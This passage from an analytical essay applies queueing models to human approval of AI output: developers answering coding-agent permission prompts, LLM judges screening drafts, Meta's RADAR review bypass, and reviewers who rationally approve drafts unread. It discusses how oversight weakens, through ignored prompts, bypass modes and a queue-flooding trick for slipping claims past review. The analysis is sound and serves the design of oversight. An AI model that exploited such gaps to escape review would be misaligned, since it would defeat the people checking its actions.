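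Authors can supply some of the context with the item. Computer Weekly recommends that they attach a summary, the test results and a description of the risks, and Newman and colleagues found that developers rated moving work from reviewers to authors among the more helpful strategies. A summary that takes five minutes to write and saves a reviewer unfamiliar with the work ten minutes is worthwhile even when the author is as busy as the reviewer.

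### Quick items behind slow ones

Pooling can lengthen the average wait even when reviewers never tire and know everything. In their survey of the theory, Song and colleagues cite Rothkopf and Rech (1987) among those who found that combining customers with different processing needs can reduce the benefit of pooling.

Suppose one reviewer approves refunds, which take exactly 2 minutes each and arrive at a rate of 24 an hour. Another approves contracts, which take exactly an hour each and arrive at a rate of four every five hours. Each reviewer is busy 80% of the time. By the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, refunds wait 4 minutes on average and contracts wait 2 hours. Nearly all the items are refunds, so the average wait across all items is about 8 minutes.

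If the two reviewers merge their queues and take items in order of arrival, refunds can end up waiting behind contracts. A common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by the variability factor (1 + cs²)/2, which is about 4 for this mixture. This gives an average wait of about 28 minutes for refunds and contracts alike. The approximation is rough for small pools with such uneven work, but even half that wait would be well above 8 minutes.

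The merger cuts the average wait for contracts from 2 hours to about half an hour. Whether it is a good trade depends on how much harm delay does to each kind of item, which an average over all items doesn't show. The argument for separate queues also applies only if they divide quick work from slow. Ten personal queues that each receive the same mixture have the disadvantages of both arrangements, because refunds still wait behind contracts and some reviewers still sit idle while others have a backlog.

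### Sharing part of the queue

Full pooling suits an approval gate when any reviewer can judge any item at about the same speed and reviews take similar lengths of time. Refunds probably qualify. A shared queue also needs somebody responsible for old items, because each reviewer can leave the awkward ones for a colleague. For changes to a payment system, where only a few people know the code, reviewers in a full pool would either be slow or approve changes they don't understand.

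Many gates can get much of the benefit of a shared queue without merging the queues. For example, each reviewer can keep a personal queue, and anyone who runs out of work can take a waiting item from someone else's. Under the assumptions of Erlang C, the average wait is then exactly the same as in a shared queue, because nobody is idle while work waits. Reviewers would still handle many of the items assigned to them, so less context is lost, and each can see their own list.

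In partial pooling, only a few reviewers train for two queues. Suppose two teams of five handle different kinds of item, and each team can clear 10 an hour. One day the first team receives 12 an hour and the second receives 6. If nobody can switch, the first team ends an eight-hour day with a backlog of about 16, while the second is idle for 40% of its time. If one member of the second team is trained for both kinds and moves over, the first team can clear 12 an hour and the second can still clear 8. This stops the backlog's steady growth with one cross-trained reviewer, whereas full pooling would require all ten to be cross-trained. Moving a second reviewer would give the first team some spare capacity but leave the second team with none.

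Cross-training is most useful between queues that are busy at different times, such as a shop's refunds and its suppliers' invoices. It does nothing on a day when both teams are overloaded.

The same idea can reduce the delays caused by a senior-only rule. Seniors can take ordinary drafts whenever no draft that needs them is waiting, so they don't sit idle while the other seven have a backlog. In the example with 30% of drafts reserved for seniors, the overall average wait would probably be between 0.20 and 0.57 service times. The drawback is that a critical change may arrive just after the last free senior has opened a routine one. A company that cares most about critical changes could keep one senior out of the ordinary queue or train a fourth person to approve critical changes. With the same amount of reserved work, a fourth approver would lower the seniors' utilization from 80% to 60%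 and the average wait for reserved drafts from 1.08 service times to about 0.18.

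## One person approving for several agents

A developer who runs several coding agents at once is often the only person who can approve their actions. Each agent edits files and runs commands until it reaches an action that needs permission, then shows a prompt and stops. Several agents may stop within a few minutes of each other, and the developer answers them one at a time.

Most formulas so far describe an open queue, in which items keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. But an agent that has stopped at a prompt can't send another request until it gets an answer. If six of ten agents are stopped, only the other four can add to the queue, and the gate can't hold more than ten requests at once. This is a closed queue, so overload leaves agents idle instead of making the backlog grow without limit.

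### The machine-repair model

Textbooks usually explain closed queues with a mechanic who looks after a row of machines. Here the machines are agents, a breakdown is a permission prompt, and the mechanic is the developer. Suppose an agent runs for an average of 20 minutes before it stops, and each prompt needs an average of 2 minutes of the developer's attention, with both times exponentially distributed. An agent also goes back to work after a rejection, so "approvals" below means all answered prompts.

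A running agent stops three times per hour of running. With N agents, of which k are stopped, requests therefore arrive at a rate of 3(N − k) an hour. The developer answers 30 an hour whenever at least one agent is stopped. As in the derivation of the Erlang C formula, moves from k − 1 stopped agents to k are as frequent as moves back, so

3(N − k + 1) × P(k − 1) = 30 × P(k)

where P(k) is the share of time with exactly k agents stopped. Each state is (N − k + 1)/10 times as likely as the one before.

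With five agents, the state with none stopped has a weight of 1, and the states with one to five stopped have weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.06, 0.012 and 0.0012. The weights add up to 1.773, so the developer is free 1/1.773 of the time, or 56.4%, and busy the other 43.6%. At 30 approvals per busy hour, the developer completes 13.1 approvals an hour.

Little's law, applied to the whole loop, then gives the wait. The loop always contains five agents, and each lap includes one approval, so at 13.1 approvals an hour the average lap takes 5/13.1 of an hour, or 22.9 minutes. Subtracting 20 minutes of running and 2 minutes of attention leaves a wait of 0.9 minutes.

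| Agents | Approvals per hour | Mean wait | Agents running, on average | Developer's utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.9 min | 4.4 | 44% |
| 10 | 23.6 | 3.5 min | 7.9 | 79% |
| 11 | 25.1 | 4.3 min | 8.4 | 84% |
| 15 | 28.9 | 9.1 min | 9.6 | 96% |
| 20 | 29.9 | 18.1 min | 10.0 | 99.8% |

The delay curve for an open queue greatly overestimates waits here. At 99.8% utilization and 2 minutes per item, it predicts an average wait of about 18 hours, but the actual average with twenty agents is 18 minutes. With ten agents, it predicts 7.3 minutes instead of 3.5. Requests arrive less often when many agents are already waiting for approval, so a new request tends to find a shorter queue than someone checking at a random time would.

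### What another agent adds

If every run took exactly 20 minutes and every answer exactly 2, an agent would need the developer for 2 minutes of each 22-minute lap. The developer's time would be full at

(20 + 2)/2 = 11 agents

Up to this number of agents, called the saturation point, agents whose requests arrive at regular, well-spaced times would never wait, and each would add 2.7 approvals an hour. Beyond it, each additional agent would add no approvals and would lengthen every agent's cycle by 2 minutes of waiting.

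When times are irregular, the approval rate levels off gradually as agents are added, rather than abruptly. In the model, the sixth agent adds 2.4 approvals an hour, the eleventh adds 1.5 and the sixteenth adds 0.4. The twentieth adds about one approval every 18 hours.

The effect on finished work depends on how many approvals each task needs. If a task needs six, it takes about 2 hours 33 minutes on average with ten agents and 4 hours with twenty. The developer finishes 27% more tasks per hour with twenty, but each takes 57% longer. Running twenty could still be sensible, because a stopped agent generates nothing and so costs little, unlike an expensive factory machine. But the developer has more unfinished tasks to keep in mind, and approvals are more likely to come too late to be useful.

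Approvals per hour are a poor measure of how much work agents do. If agents run for 20 minutes between prompts and each prompt takes 2 minutes of the developer's attention, an average of at most 20/2 = 10 agents can be running, however many the developer starts. If agents ran for 40 minutes between prompts, the ceiling would still be 30 approvals an hour, but an average of up to 20 agents could be running. Keeping the 20-minute runs but cutting the attention per prompt to 1 minute would also raise the limit to 20 running agents.

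Longer runs let one person handle more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than run time. An agent that works for 40 minutes instead of 20 may produce twice as much to check. If checking then takes 4 minutes instead of 2, the saturation point is still 11 agents.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers arrived at the same ratio when they asked how many robots one person could control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as an estimate of that number. They define neglect tolerance as the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction effort as, roughly, the time a person must spend on the robot.

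Fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect tolerance) / interaction effort

With 2 minutes of effort and 20 minutes of neglect tolerance, fan-out is 11, the saturation point of the queueing model.

The formula treats the two quantities as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots. The person must choose which robot to attend to next and then work out what it was doing and what has gone wrong. They suspect that this second step, which they call context acquisition, limits fan-out more than anything else.

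Context acquisition matters most when prompts are quick to answer. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission after every 2 minutes of running, and each answer takes 10 seconds. The saturation point is 13 agents, but it falls to 5 if the developer needs another 20 seconds to find the right window and recall the task. In the original example, the same 20 seconds would lower the saturation point only from 11 to between 9 and 10.

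Adding agents can reduce total output if each one increases the time needed for every prompt. If a prompt takes the original 2 minutes plus 6 seconds for each agent after the first, the developer gives 12.6 approvals an hour with five agents, 19.2 with eleven and 15.4 with twenty.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, and each person had 18 robots, more than anyone was expected to use. Fan-out was the average number of robots making progress. When obstacles covered 35% of the maze, fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 for robots that planned a route around nearby ones. When obstacles covered 22%, it was 9.1 for the planning robots. Fan-out therefore varied about sixfold with the same interface and similar groups of people, depending on how often the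 robots got stuck.

This counts robots in motion, so it corresponds to the queueing model's ceiling of 10 running agents, one less than the saturation point.

The races give less clear evidence on whether attention per robot rises with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood couldn't observe thinking time, so they calculated interaction effort by dividing a robot's average active time by fan-out. When they slowed down one type of robot, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4, and calculated effort rose by 40%. But for the simplest robots, calculated effort was highest at the fastest speed, when fan-out was lowest. Olsen and Wood attribute this to people working differently when they can barely keep one robot moving. The evidence for rising effort is therefore suggestive but limited, and it doesn't support precise conclusions about prompts from coding agents.

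### Prompts that nobody notices

The machine-repair model assumes that a free developer starts on a waiting prompt at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is often untrue for people who supervise drones. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't realized that it needs help. They add both delays to the fan-out formula:

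Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In one test bed, a single operator supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes had to give the command to arm or fire.

Including the waits cut the formula's predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest part of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. The cut was still 36% with the most automated arrangement, in which the operator stepped in only for exceptions. The experiment always used four drones, so it did not show how people cope with eight or twelve.

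The formula also penalizes waits in the queue heavily, because while one drone waits, the operator is helping another, and that time already counts as interaction. For ten coding agents with an average wait of 3.5 minutes, it gives a capacity of fewer than five, although the ten get 80% more approvals per hour than five would. A limit that strict makes sense when waiting is itself dangerous, as it can be for an aircraft, but for code the wait is mostly an inconvenience.

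If the developer takes an average of 5 minutes to notice each prompt, approvals with five agents fall from 13.1 an hour to 10.8, and the developer's utilization falls from 44% to 36%. A louder notification would do more good than adding agents, though somebody looking only at utilization would conclude that the developer could take on more. With twenty agents the delay hardly matters, because the developer always has another prompt to answer.

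### The 70% figure

Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies that found operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Queueing theory has no threshold at that level, since waits rise smoothly as utilization passes 70%. Any sudden drop in performance must come from how people work under load, and it might occur at a different percentage for another task.

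A rule of thumb of at most 70% utilization would limit the developer in the example to eight agents (66% utilization), because a ninth would raise utilization to 73%. With eight agents, the developer would give 19.9 approvals an hour, about two-thirds of the ceiling.

The limit would be lower if the developer also spent time watching agents that haven't asked for anything. Olsen and Wood saw people do this with robots they didn't trust, and some redirected a robot before it got stuck. If watching takes 15 minutes of every hour, five agents bring the developer to about 69%.

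Cummings and Mitchell report that people in earlier simulations controlled one to twelve aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles. A more recent Coventry University study found that one person could efficiently supervise five automated road vehicles without being overwhelmed. Five is not a reliable estimate of how many coding agents a developer can handle, because that number depends on how long the agents run and how much attention they need. Both change with the agent, the task and the permission settings.

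The same factors that limit how many robots one person can supervise also apply to coding agents: running time relative to the attention needed, time lost switching between agents, and prompts that go unnoticed. The work must also be divisible. Olsen and Wood found that extra robots were useless when too little of the maze was left to search, and extra coding agents may similarly get in each other's way if they all change the same files.

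The consequences of waiting transfer less well from drones to coding agents. A drone keeps flying while its operator is busy, but a coding agent can usually pause without doing harm. Unlike the participants in these experiments, developers also have other work, so a prompt may go unanswered during a meeting. Developers who are tired of answering prompts can also turn them off.

### How often people say yes

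Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. The samples may differ, so the posts don't establish that the rate rose.

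Most commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without looking. But it does mean that the gate takes a lot of time for each action it blocks. In the example with ten agents, an average of 2.1 are waiting at any time, and the developer answers 23.6 prompts an hour. If the developer rejects 3% of them, each rejection takes about 3 agent-hours of waiting and more than an hour of the developer's time. At a rejection rate of 39%, each would take 14 agent-minutes of waiting and 5 minutes of the developer's time. Plans take longer to read than commands, and not every rejection prevents a mistake, but the difference is large enough to suggest that reviewing plans is a better use of developers' attention.

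Many users skip some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and about 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy.

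One possible reason is that it shortens the agents' waits. In the machine-repair model, a developer with twenty agents who lets five of them run without prompts cuts the average wait for the other fifteen from 18 minutes to 9, and the five never wait at all. With only five agents in total, the average wait is already under a minute, so there is little to gain. But the interruptions may bother people more than the agents' waiting time does, and we can't separate the two effects using Anthropic's figures.

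People can also keep answering prompts but pay less attention to them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and their mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them. Developers may be more careful with their own code. The decline over a session may also be partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up more of the late data. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the comparison. Even so, real reviewers who caught dangerous commands at three times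 the testers' 13.6% rate would still miss most of them.

Inattention makes the queue look better, as it did with the hurried refund reviewer. If the person spends 10 seconds on each prompt instead of 2 minutes, the saturation point rises from 11 agents to 121.

### Gates that free the machine

The discussion so far has assumed a blocking gate, where a waiting agent keeps its place on the machine that runs it. Apache Airflow, open-source software for scheduling automated tasks, has had both blocking and non-blocking gates. According to Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, a task in versions 3.1 and 3.2 keeps running while it waits for a reviewer. It checks for an answer every 10 seconds by default and occupies its worker slot, the capacity to run one task, throughout. From version 3.3 on, Airflow pauses the task and frees the slot. When the reviewer answers, the scheduler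 starts the task again in a new process.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a similar gate for agents on the company's platform. The gate stores the state of the work, so a request can wait for months without keeping an agent running.

In the example with twenty agents, about half are stopped at any time, so parking them frees about half the slots on average. If the developer still has only those twenty tasks, the queue stays closed, and the approvals per hour and the waits don't change.

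They do change if each free slot starts another task. A slot that is always working produces 3 requests an hour, no matter how many earlier requests are waiting. The queue is then open again and the delay curve applies:

| Worker slots | Blocking: approvals per hour | Blocking: mean wait | Non-blocking: approvals per hour | Non-blocking: mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.9 min | 15 | 2 min |
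| 8 | 19.9 | 2.2 min | 24 | 8 min |
| 9 | 21.8 | 2.8 min | 27 | 18 min |
| 10 | 23.6 | 3.5 min | 30 at most | grows without limit |

With eight slots, non-blocking gates give 21% more approvals for six extra minutes of waiting, which is probably a good trade. With ten slots, the non-blocking queue has no steady state. Blocking gates slow the agents down when the developer falls behind, and non-blocking gates remove that limit without giving the developer any more time.

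The difference is greatest when the developer goes home. Ten agents behind blocking gates run for another 20 minutes on average and then stop until morning. If ten slots instead keep starting new tasks for 15 hours, 450 requests will be waiting. Reviewing them would take the developer 15 hours, or nearly two working days, even if no more arrived. Limiting the number of parked tasks to what the developer could manage would make this a closed queue again.

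Time limits don't solve the problem by themselves. In Airflow, a task fails when its review time runs out. If the workflow retries failed tasks, the same request can return to the same busy reviewer. Without the setting that saves earlier results, the retry also repeats the agent's work.

Cloudflare shows how to send a reminder after 4 hours and refer the request to a manager after 24 hours. The reminder helps if the reviewer has overlooked the request, but if the reviewer has 450 others to answer first, only referring it to the manager adds capacity.

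## Automated screening before or instead of the human reviewer

Software that checks AI output can reduce the amount of human review, whereas reminders and time limits don't give reviewers any more time. A company can use this software as a screen or a bypass. A screen checks output before a person sees it and returns bad output to the AI system, so a person still approves everything that takes effect. A bypass releases output that looks safe without human review. A screen's mistakes create some extra work, while a bypass's mistakes let faulty refunds or code changes go through.

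### A judge ahead of the reviewers

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model a workflow with three stations. AI workers produce drafts, language models called judges screen some or all of them, and human reviewers decide on the drafts that pass or skip screening. A draft that a judge or a reviewer rejects goes back to the AI workers, and the new attempt has the same chance of error as the old one. A judge can return a correct draft (a false rejection) or let an incorrect one through to the reviewer (a false acceptance).

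In one of their numerical examples, 30% of drafts are incorrect, and the judges reject 10% of the correct drafts and accept 20% of the incorrect ones. Of every 100 drafts they screen, 63 correct and 6 incorrect ones reach a reviewer, and 31 go back. Without a judge, each finished item takes an average of 1.43 drafts and 1.43 human reviews. With one, it takes 1.59 drafts but only 1.10 reviews. Screening therefore adds 11% to the AI workers' load and removes 23% of the reviewers'. (A judge that passes incorrect drafts as readily as correct ones removes nothing, and Lin and Zhang would never use it.)

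Whether that is a good trade depends on who is short of time. The example has five AI workers that each produce 20 drafts an hour, three judges that each screen 30, and reviewers who each check 10. (Lin and Zhang don't specify the unit of time, so the hour is an assumption here.) Five reviewers can check 50 drafts an hour. They finish 35 items if 70% of those drafts are correct, and 45.7 if the judges have raised the share to 91%.

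Now suppose there are ten reviewers, who can check all 100 drafts that the AI workers produce. Without screening, they finish 70 items an hour. If the judges, with the same accuracy as before, screen 90 drafts, the most they can, they wrongly return 6.3 correct ones. Output falls to 63.7 an hour, and the reviewers are idle 28% of the time.

### The four regimes

To find the best share of drafts to screen, Lin and Zhang use a fluid approximation, the same kind of flow calculation as the earlier one for the backlog of stopped cars. Choosing the best steady flow is then a linear program, a problem in which the goal and all the limits are linear in the quantities to be chosen. Those quantities are x, the number of AI workers kept busy, and v, the number of them whose drafts go to a judge. In the example, the goal is to maximize

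finished items per hour = 14(x − 0.1v)

where 14 is the number of correct drafts an AI worker produces in an hour and 0.1 is the rate of false rejections. The limits are

x ≤ 5 (AI workers)

v ≤ 4.5 and v ≤ x (judges)

2(x − 0.31v) ≤ number of reviewers

Three judges can screen the output of 4.5 AI workers. Each AI worker produces enough drafts for two reviewers, and the judges return 31% of what they screen. Solving the program for different numbers of reviewers gives these values:

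| Reviewers | Finished per hour, no screening | Finished per hour, as much screening as possible | Finished per hour, best mix | Share screened in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 100% |
| 7 | 49 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 92% |
| 8 | 56 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 65% |
| 9 | 63 | 63.7 | 67.7 | 32% |
| 10 | 70 | 63.7 | 70 | 0% |

With up to 6.2 reviewers, the best policy is to screen every draft. Between 6.2 and 7.2, the judges are at capacity, and the drafts they can't screen go straight to a reviewer. Between 7.2 and 10, the AI workers are also at capacity, and the best policy is to screen only enough drafts for the reviewers to keep up, even though the judges have spare capacity. With 10 or more reviewers, the best policy is to screen no drafts.

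Screening 100 drafts discards 7 correct ones and saves the reviewers 31 reviews. If reviewers are scarce and the AI workers have time to spare, the reviewers can use those 31 reviews on other drafts and finish about 22 more items, which more than makes up for the 7 discarded. If the reviewers already have time to review every draft, the saved reviews don't increase output, and screening only reduces it by the 7 correct drafts.

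At most approval gates the AI system can produce far more than people can check, so the top of the table usually applies. The bottom applies to a company whose agents compete for limited computing power. The regimes assume there is always more work waiting. If there isn't, the workflow finishes whatever arrives and screening affects only the wait. According to the delay curve, cutting reviews per item by 23% would lower a reviewer's utilization from 90% to 69% and the average wait for each review from 9 service times to 2.2.

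Judges may be better at some tasks than at others. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge, whose approved drafts are 95% correct but whose rejections are wrong 28% of the time, with a lenient one, whose figures are 85% and 16%. If there isn't enough judging capacity for both kinds of task, it should go to the strictly judged kind when reviewers are scarce, because each review then yields more, and to the leniently judged kind when AI workers are scarce, because fewer drafts are wasted. In between, splitting the capacity is best.

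### Simulations and a field study

Lin and Zhang tested the approximation by simulating 20 random workflows, each with three to five kinds of task. The policy they ran sends the calculated share of drafts to the judges and limits how many tasks the AI workers have in progress. Its output averaged 0.69% below the theoretical maximum at the smallest scale, and less than 0.1% below when every station was at least ten times as large.

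The paper then compares the full policy with three others that start a new task whenever an AI worker is free. The policy that screened nothing finished far fewer tasks when reviewers were scarce, and the one that screened everything overloaded the judges when reviewers were plentiful. The third screened the calculated share and finished as many tasks as the full policy, but its queue grew without limit.

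So the limit on work in progress matters at least as much as the screening. It has the same effect as the blocking gates that stop a coding agent until the developer answers. Excess tasks wait ahead of the AI workers, where some are eventually abandoned. None of the rival policies had such a limit, so the comparison can't show how well screening everything, or nothing, would do with one. The simulated workflows also follow the model's assumptions, including that human reviewers never make mistakes and that a judge that wrongly rejects one draft is no more likely to reject the next draft of the same task. A real judge could keep rejecting an unusual but correct solution and sending it back to be redone.

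Another assumption is that tasks arrive at the same rate with or without a judge. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, a language model that comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to a human maintainer. After adoption, submissions and the maintainers' review workload rose sharply at first. Later, people submitted fewer requests, while automated accounts kept submitting more. Maintainers handled people's requests faster than before, but automated requests took longer to review and merge.

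Copilot Reviewer is a weaker screen than the judges in the model because it can't return anything by itself. The automated accounts were also mostly simple rule-based bots, and AI agents accounted for only 1.7% of all requests. But quick, predictable feedback seems to encourage people to submit more, and the extra submissions can use up the reviewing time that the screen saves.

### Meta's bypass for low-risk changes

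*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some code changes land, meaning join the shared code, without a human reviewer. Meta introduced it in response to a growing review load. Over one year, code changes per developer rose 51%, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the increase, and the number of lines per change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

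A machine-learning model scores every change by its estimated risk of causing harm, especially a production incident (a failure in a live service). Meta sets its cutoffs by percentile, so a cutoff at the 5th percentile admits only the safest 5% of changes. Fixed rules also exclude some code altogether, such as code subject to financial-reporting requirements. A language model then reads the change and sends it to a person if it detects a bug, a security problem or a major restructuring, or if its confidence is below 8 out of 10.

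Meta widened the bypass in stages. Many of its AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only after 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts and few human rejections, and a daily cap limits how many changes it can land. The risk-score cutoff is the 50th percentile for runbooks with a good record, the 20th for other AI sources, and the 5th for human authors. Organizations within Meta can choose their own cutoffs, and one effectively ignores the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model. Approved automated changes land after a delay, so a person can still stop them.

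If a human author's change passes the first set of checks, the author can land it at once and get the human review afterwards, and if it passes a stricter set, it needs no review. Deferring a review spares the author the wait but doesn't reduce the reviewer's work. If reviewers are overloaded, deferred reviews will pile up like any others, but nobody will complain, because nobody is waiting for them.

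RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 (62%) of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

Those rates include the 38% of changes that RADAR reviewed but did not land. Some of these may never have landed, so they couldn't have caused an incident. If every revert and incident came from a change that RADAR landed, and the comparison rates count only landed changes, the true ratios would be about 1.6 times as high, or a little over half for reverts and about one in 31 for incidents.

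Meta also relaxed a cutoff from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the wider cutoff increased the yield without making the code less safe. Readers can't check either claim, because the paper gives no approval rate from before then and reports revert and incident rates only for all 535,290 changes together.

### Safe changes are safe under any review

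Changes that a risk model selects as safe should fail less often than others, whether or not anyone reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example target for the risk score, which is to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. At that accuracy, the flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if every change got an identical review. RADAR draws mostly on the safest half of changes or less, and then applies more checks. Selection alone could therefore produce a ratio of 50.

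Meta could test the bypass fairly by sending a random share of eligible changes to reviewers and comparing them with eligible changes that land without review. If one eligible change in 10,000 causes an incident after human review, Meta would need about 235,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the bypass doubles this rate. Reverts are more common than incidents, so a test that measured reverts would finish sooner.

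The closest thing to such a comparison is in a footnote. Experts at Meta examined every production incident from RADAR's changes and, if I read the awkward wording correctly, concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is evidence for the bypass, although the experts were judging with hindsight and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

A risk model can also do well on average but fail on the cases that matter. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, tested a method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. When the costly cases are rare, the method can reach 90% by covering 96% of the ordinary cases and fewer than 1% of the costly ones. Calibrating it separately for each kind of case raised coverage of the rare, costly cases by an average of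 61.7 percentage points across 15 datasets. A company that relies on a bypass should measure how many of the harmful items the bypass would have stopped, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of this.

### The 330% reduction

According to the abstract, RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, and the paper doesn't define the figure. The reduction would be 77% if the figure means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, or 70% if it means that they took 3.3 times as long.

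The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by only 35%. Medians don't add exactly, but if they added like averages, a 35% cut in review time could shorten the whole process by at most 35%. At least half of the overall reduction would then have come from something else, such as authors landing changes sooner after approval. Selection also affects these figures, because people probably review low-risk changes faster. Adams and colleagues describe their method as a difference-in-differences comparison but do not publish its full specification.

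### Forty percent of the items, 12% of the work

RADAR landed 62% of the changes it reviewed, but Adams and colleagues don't report reviewers' hours, so we can't tell how much reviewing it saved. Low-risk items tend to be quick to review. Suppose that 40% of the items at a gate take 2 minutes each and the other 60% take 10. The average is 6.8 minutes, of which the quick items contribute 0.8. Releasing all the quick items without human review removes 40% of the items but only 12% of the work.

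A reviewer at 95% utilization would therefore drop to 84%, not to the 57% one might expect from the item count. A reviewer at 120% would still be overloaded, at 106%. The average review would take 10 minutes instead of 6.8, so a manager watching the cost per review might think something had gone wrong.

For a gate just below its limit, though, 12% makes a large difference. With random arrivals and a starting utilization of 95%, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives an average wait of 86 minutes before the release and 26 minutes for the remaining items after it. At a starting utilization of 80%, the wait falls from 18 minutes to 12.

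The relief may not last. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies review systems whose load grows by a fixed percentage each year. If capacity stays the same, removing a share s of the load for good postpones the overload by

ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(1 + g) years

where g is the yearly growth rate. At 30% growth, removing 12% buys less than six months. The calculation assumes that the remaining load grows as fast as before. If most of the growth is in low-risk items, the bypass will absorb it. That may be the case at Meta, where agents account for most of the additional changes and many of their jobs are routine.

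### The bypass that nobody planned

Reviewers can also bypass the gate by approving items unread, as some may have done at the company that doubled its pull requests. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational response to a queue, even when the reviewer is neither lazy nor tired.

In their model, the reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. Checking it for r hours reduces the remaining risk to πe^(−κr), where κ measures how effective the checking is. An error that escapes costs K. An hour of the reviewer's attention costs θ, which reflects the delay to everything else in the queue. The reviewer wants to minimize

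θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first moments of checking reduce the expected loss at a rate of κKπ an hour and cost θ an hour, so checking is worthwhile only if π is above

π* = θ/(κK)

The reviewer passes a draft without checking it if the probability of an error is below the threshold π*. Otherwise, the reviewer checks the draft until that probability falls to π*, so a checked draft still contains an error with probability π*.

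The cost θ depends on how congested the queue is, and the queue depends on how long reviewers spend checking, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value of θ at which the two are consistent. In their example, a riskier mix of drafts causes more rework and a longer queue, which raises θ and moves the threshold from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a perceived risk of 30% then gets no checking instead of 31 minutes, and one with a risk of 60% gets 18 minutes instead of 52.

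Their parameters also give the averages over all drafts:

| | Original mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40% | 69% |
| Checking threshold | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Drafts passed without checking | 25% | 10% |
| Average checking time per draft | 32 min | 21 min |
| Drafts with an error that escapes | 9% | 32% |
| Utilization | 50% | 62% |

The share of unchecked drafts falls because few drafts in the riskier mix look safe. At the old threshold, it would have fallen to 2%. But even when the review desk is not overloaded, reviewers spend a third less time on the average draft when drafts are more likely to be wrong, and more than three times as many errors escape.

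The size of the effect comes from invented numbers, and few companies would keep an AI system whose drafts were wrong 40% of the time. The model also assumes that reviewers take into account the delay to everyone else in the queue. Reviewers would check more than the formula recommends if they were blamed only for errors, and less if they heard only about delays.

The advantage of a planned bypass is that somebody chose its cutoff in advance and can look up what it released. The level of risk it allows may still drift. If Meta recalculates its percentiles as changes get riskier overall, the safest 50% will be riskier too, and RADAR will release them under the same rule.

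### Letting software watch the queue

The burden of a review depends on the queue, so a rule for bypassing review could explicitly account for the queue. Lin and Zhang cite work by Lykouris and Weng (2024) on this kind of decision, in which an AI system chooses whether to defer to people who may already be busy.

At the overloaded refund desk, the agent sends an average of 12 drafts an hour at random times, and the reviewer can clear 10. Suppose software can recognize half the drafts as low-risk, and that this half contains only 10% of the faulty drafts. Review times are exponential, with the same mean for both halves.

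| Drafts released without review | Share of all drafts | Share of faulty drafts | Mean wait for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the low-risk drafts, at all times | 25% | 5% | 54 min |
| Any draft that finds ten at the gate | 19% | 19% | 36 min |
| Low-risk drafts that find five or more at the gate | 23% | 5% | 21 min |

Releasing drafts only when the queue is long shortens the wait because the reviewer rarely runs out of work. But a rule based only on queue length releases nearly four times as many faulty drafts as one based only on risk. Combining the two gives the shortest wait and releases no more faulty drafts than the queue-only rule.

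All rules that depend on the queue are vulnerable because an outsider may be able to lengthen it. A fraudster could submit many complaints and then slip in a claim that looks low-risk. The company would also release the most unreviewed drafts on its busiest days, when it may be least able to deal with the consequences.

### Bypass or review everything

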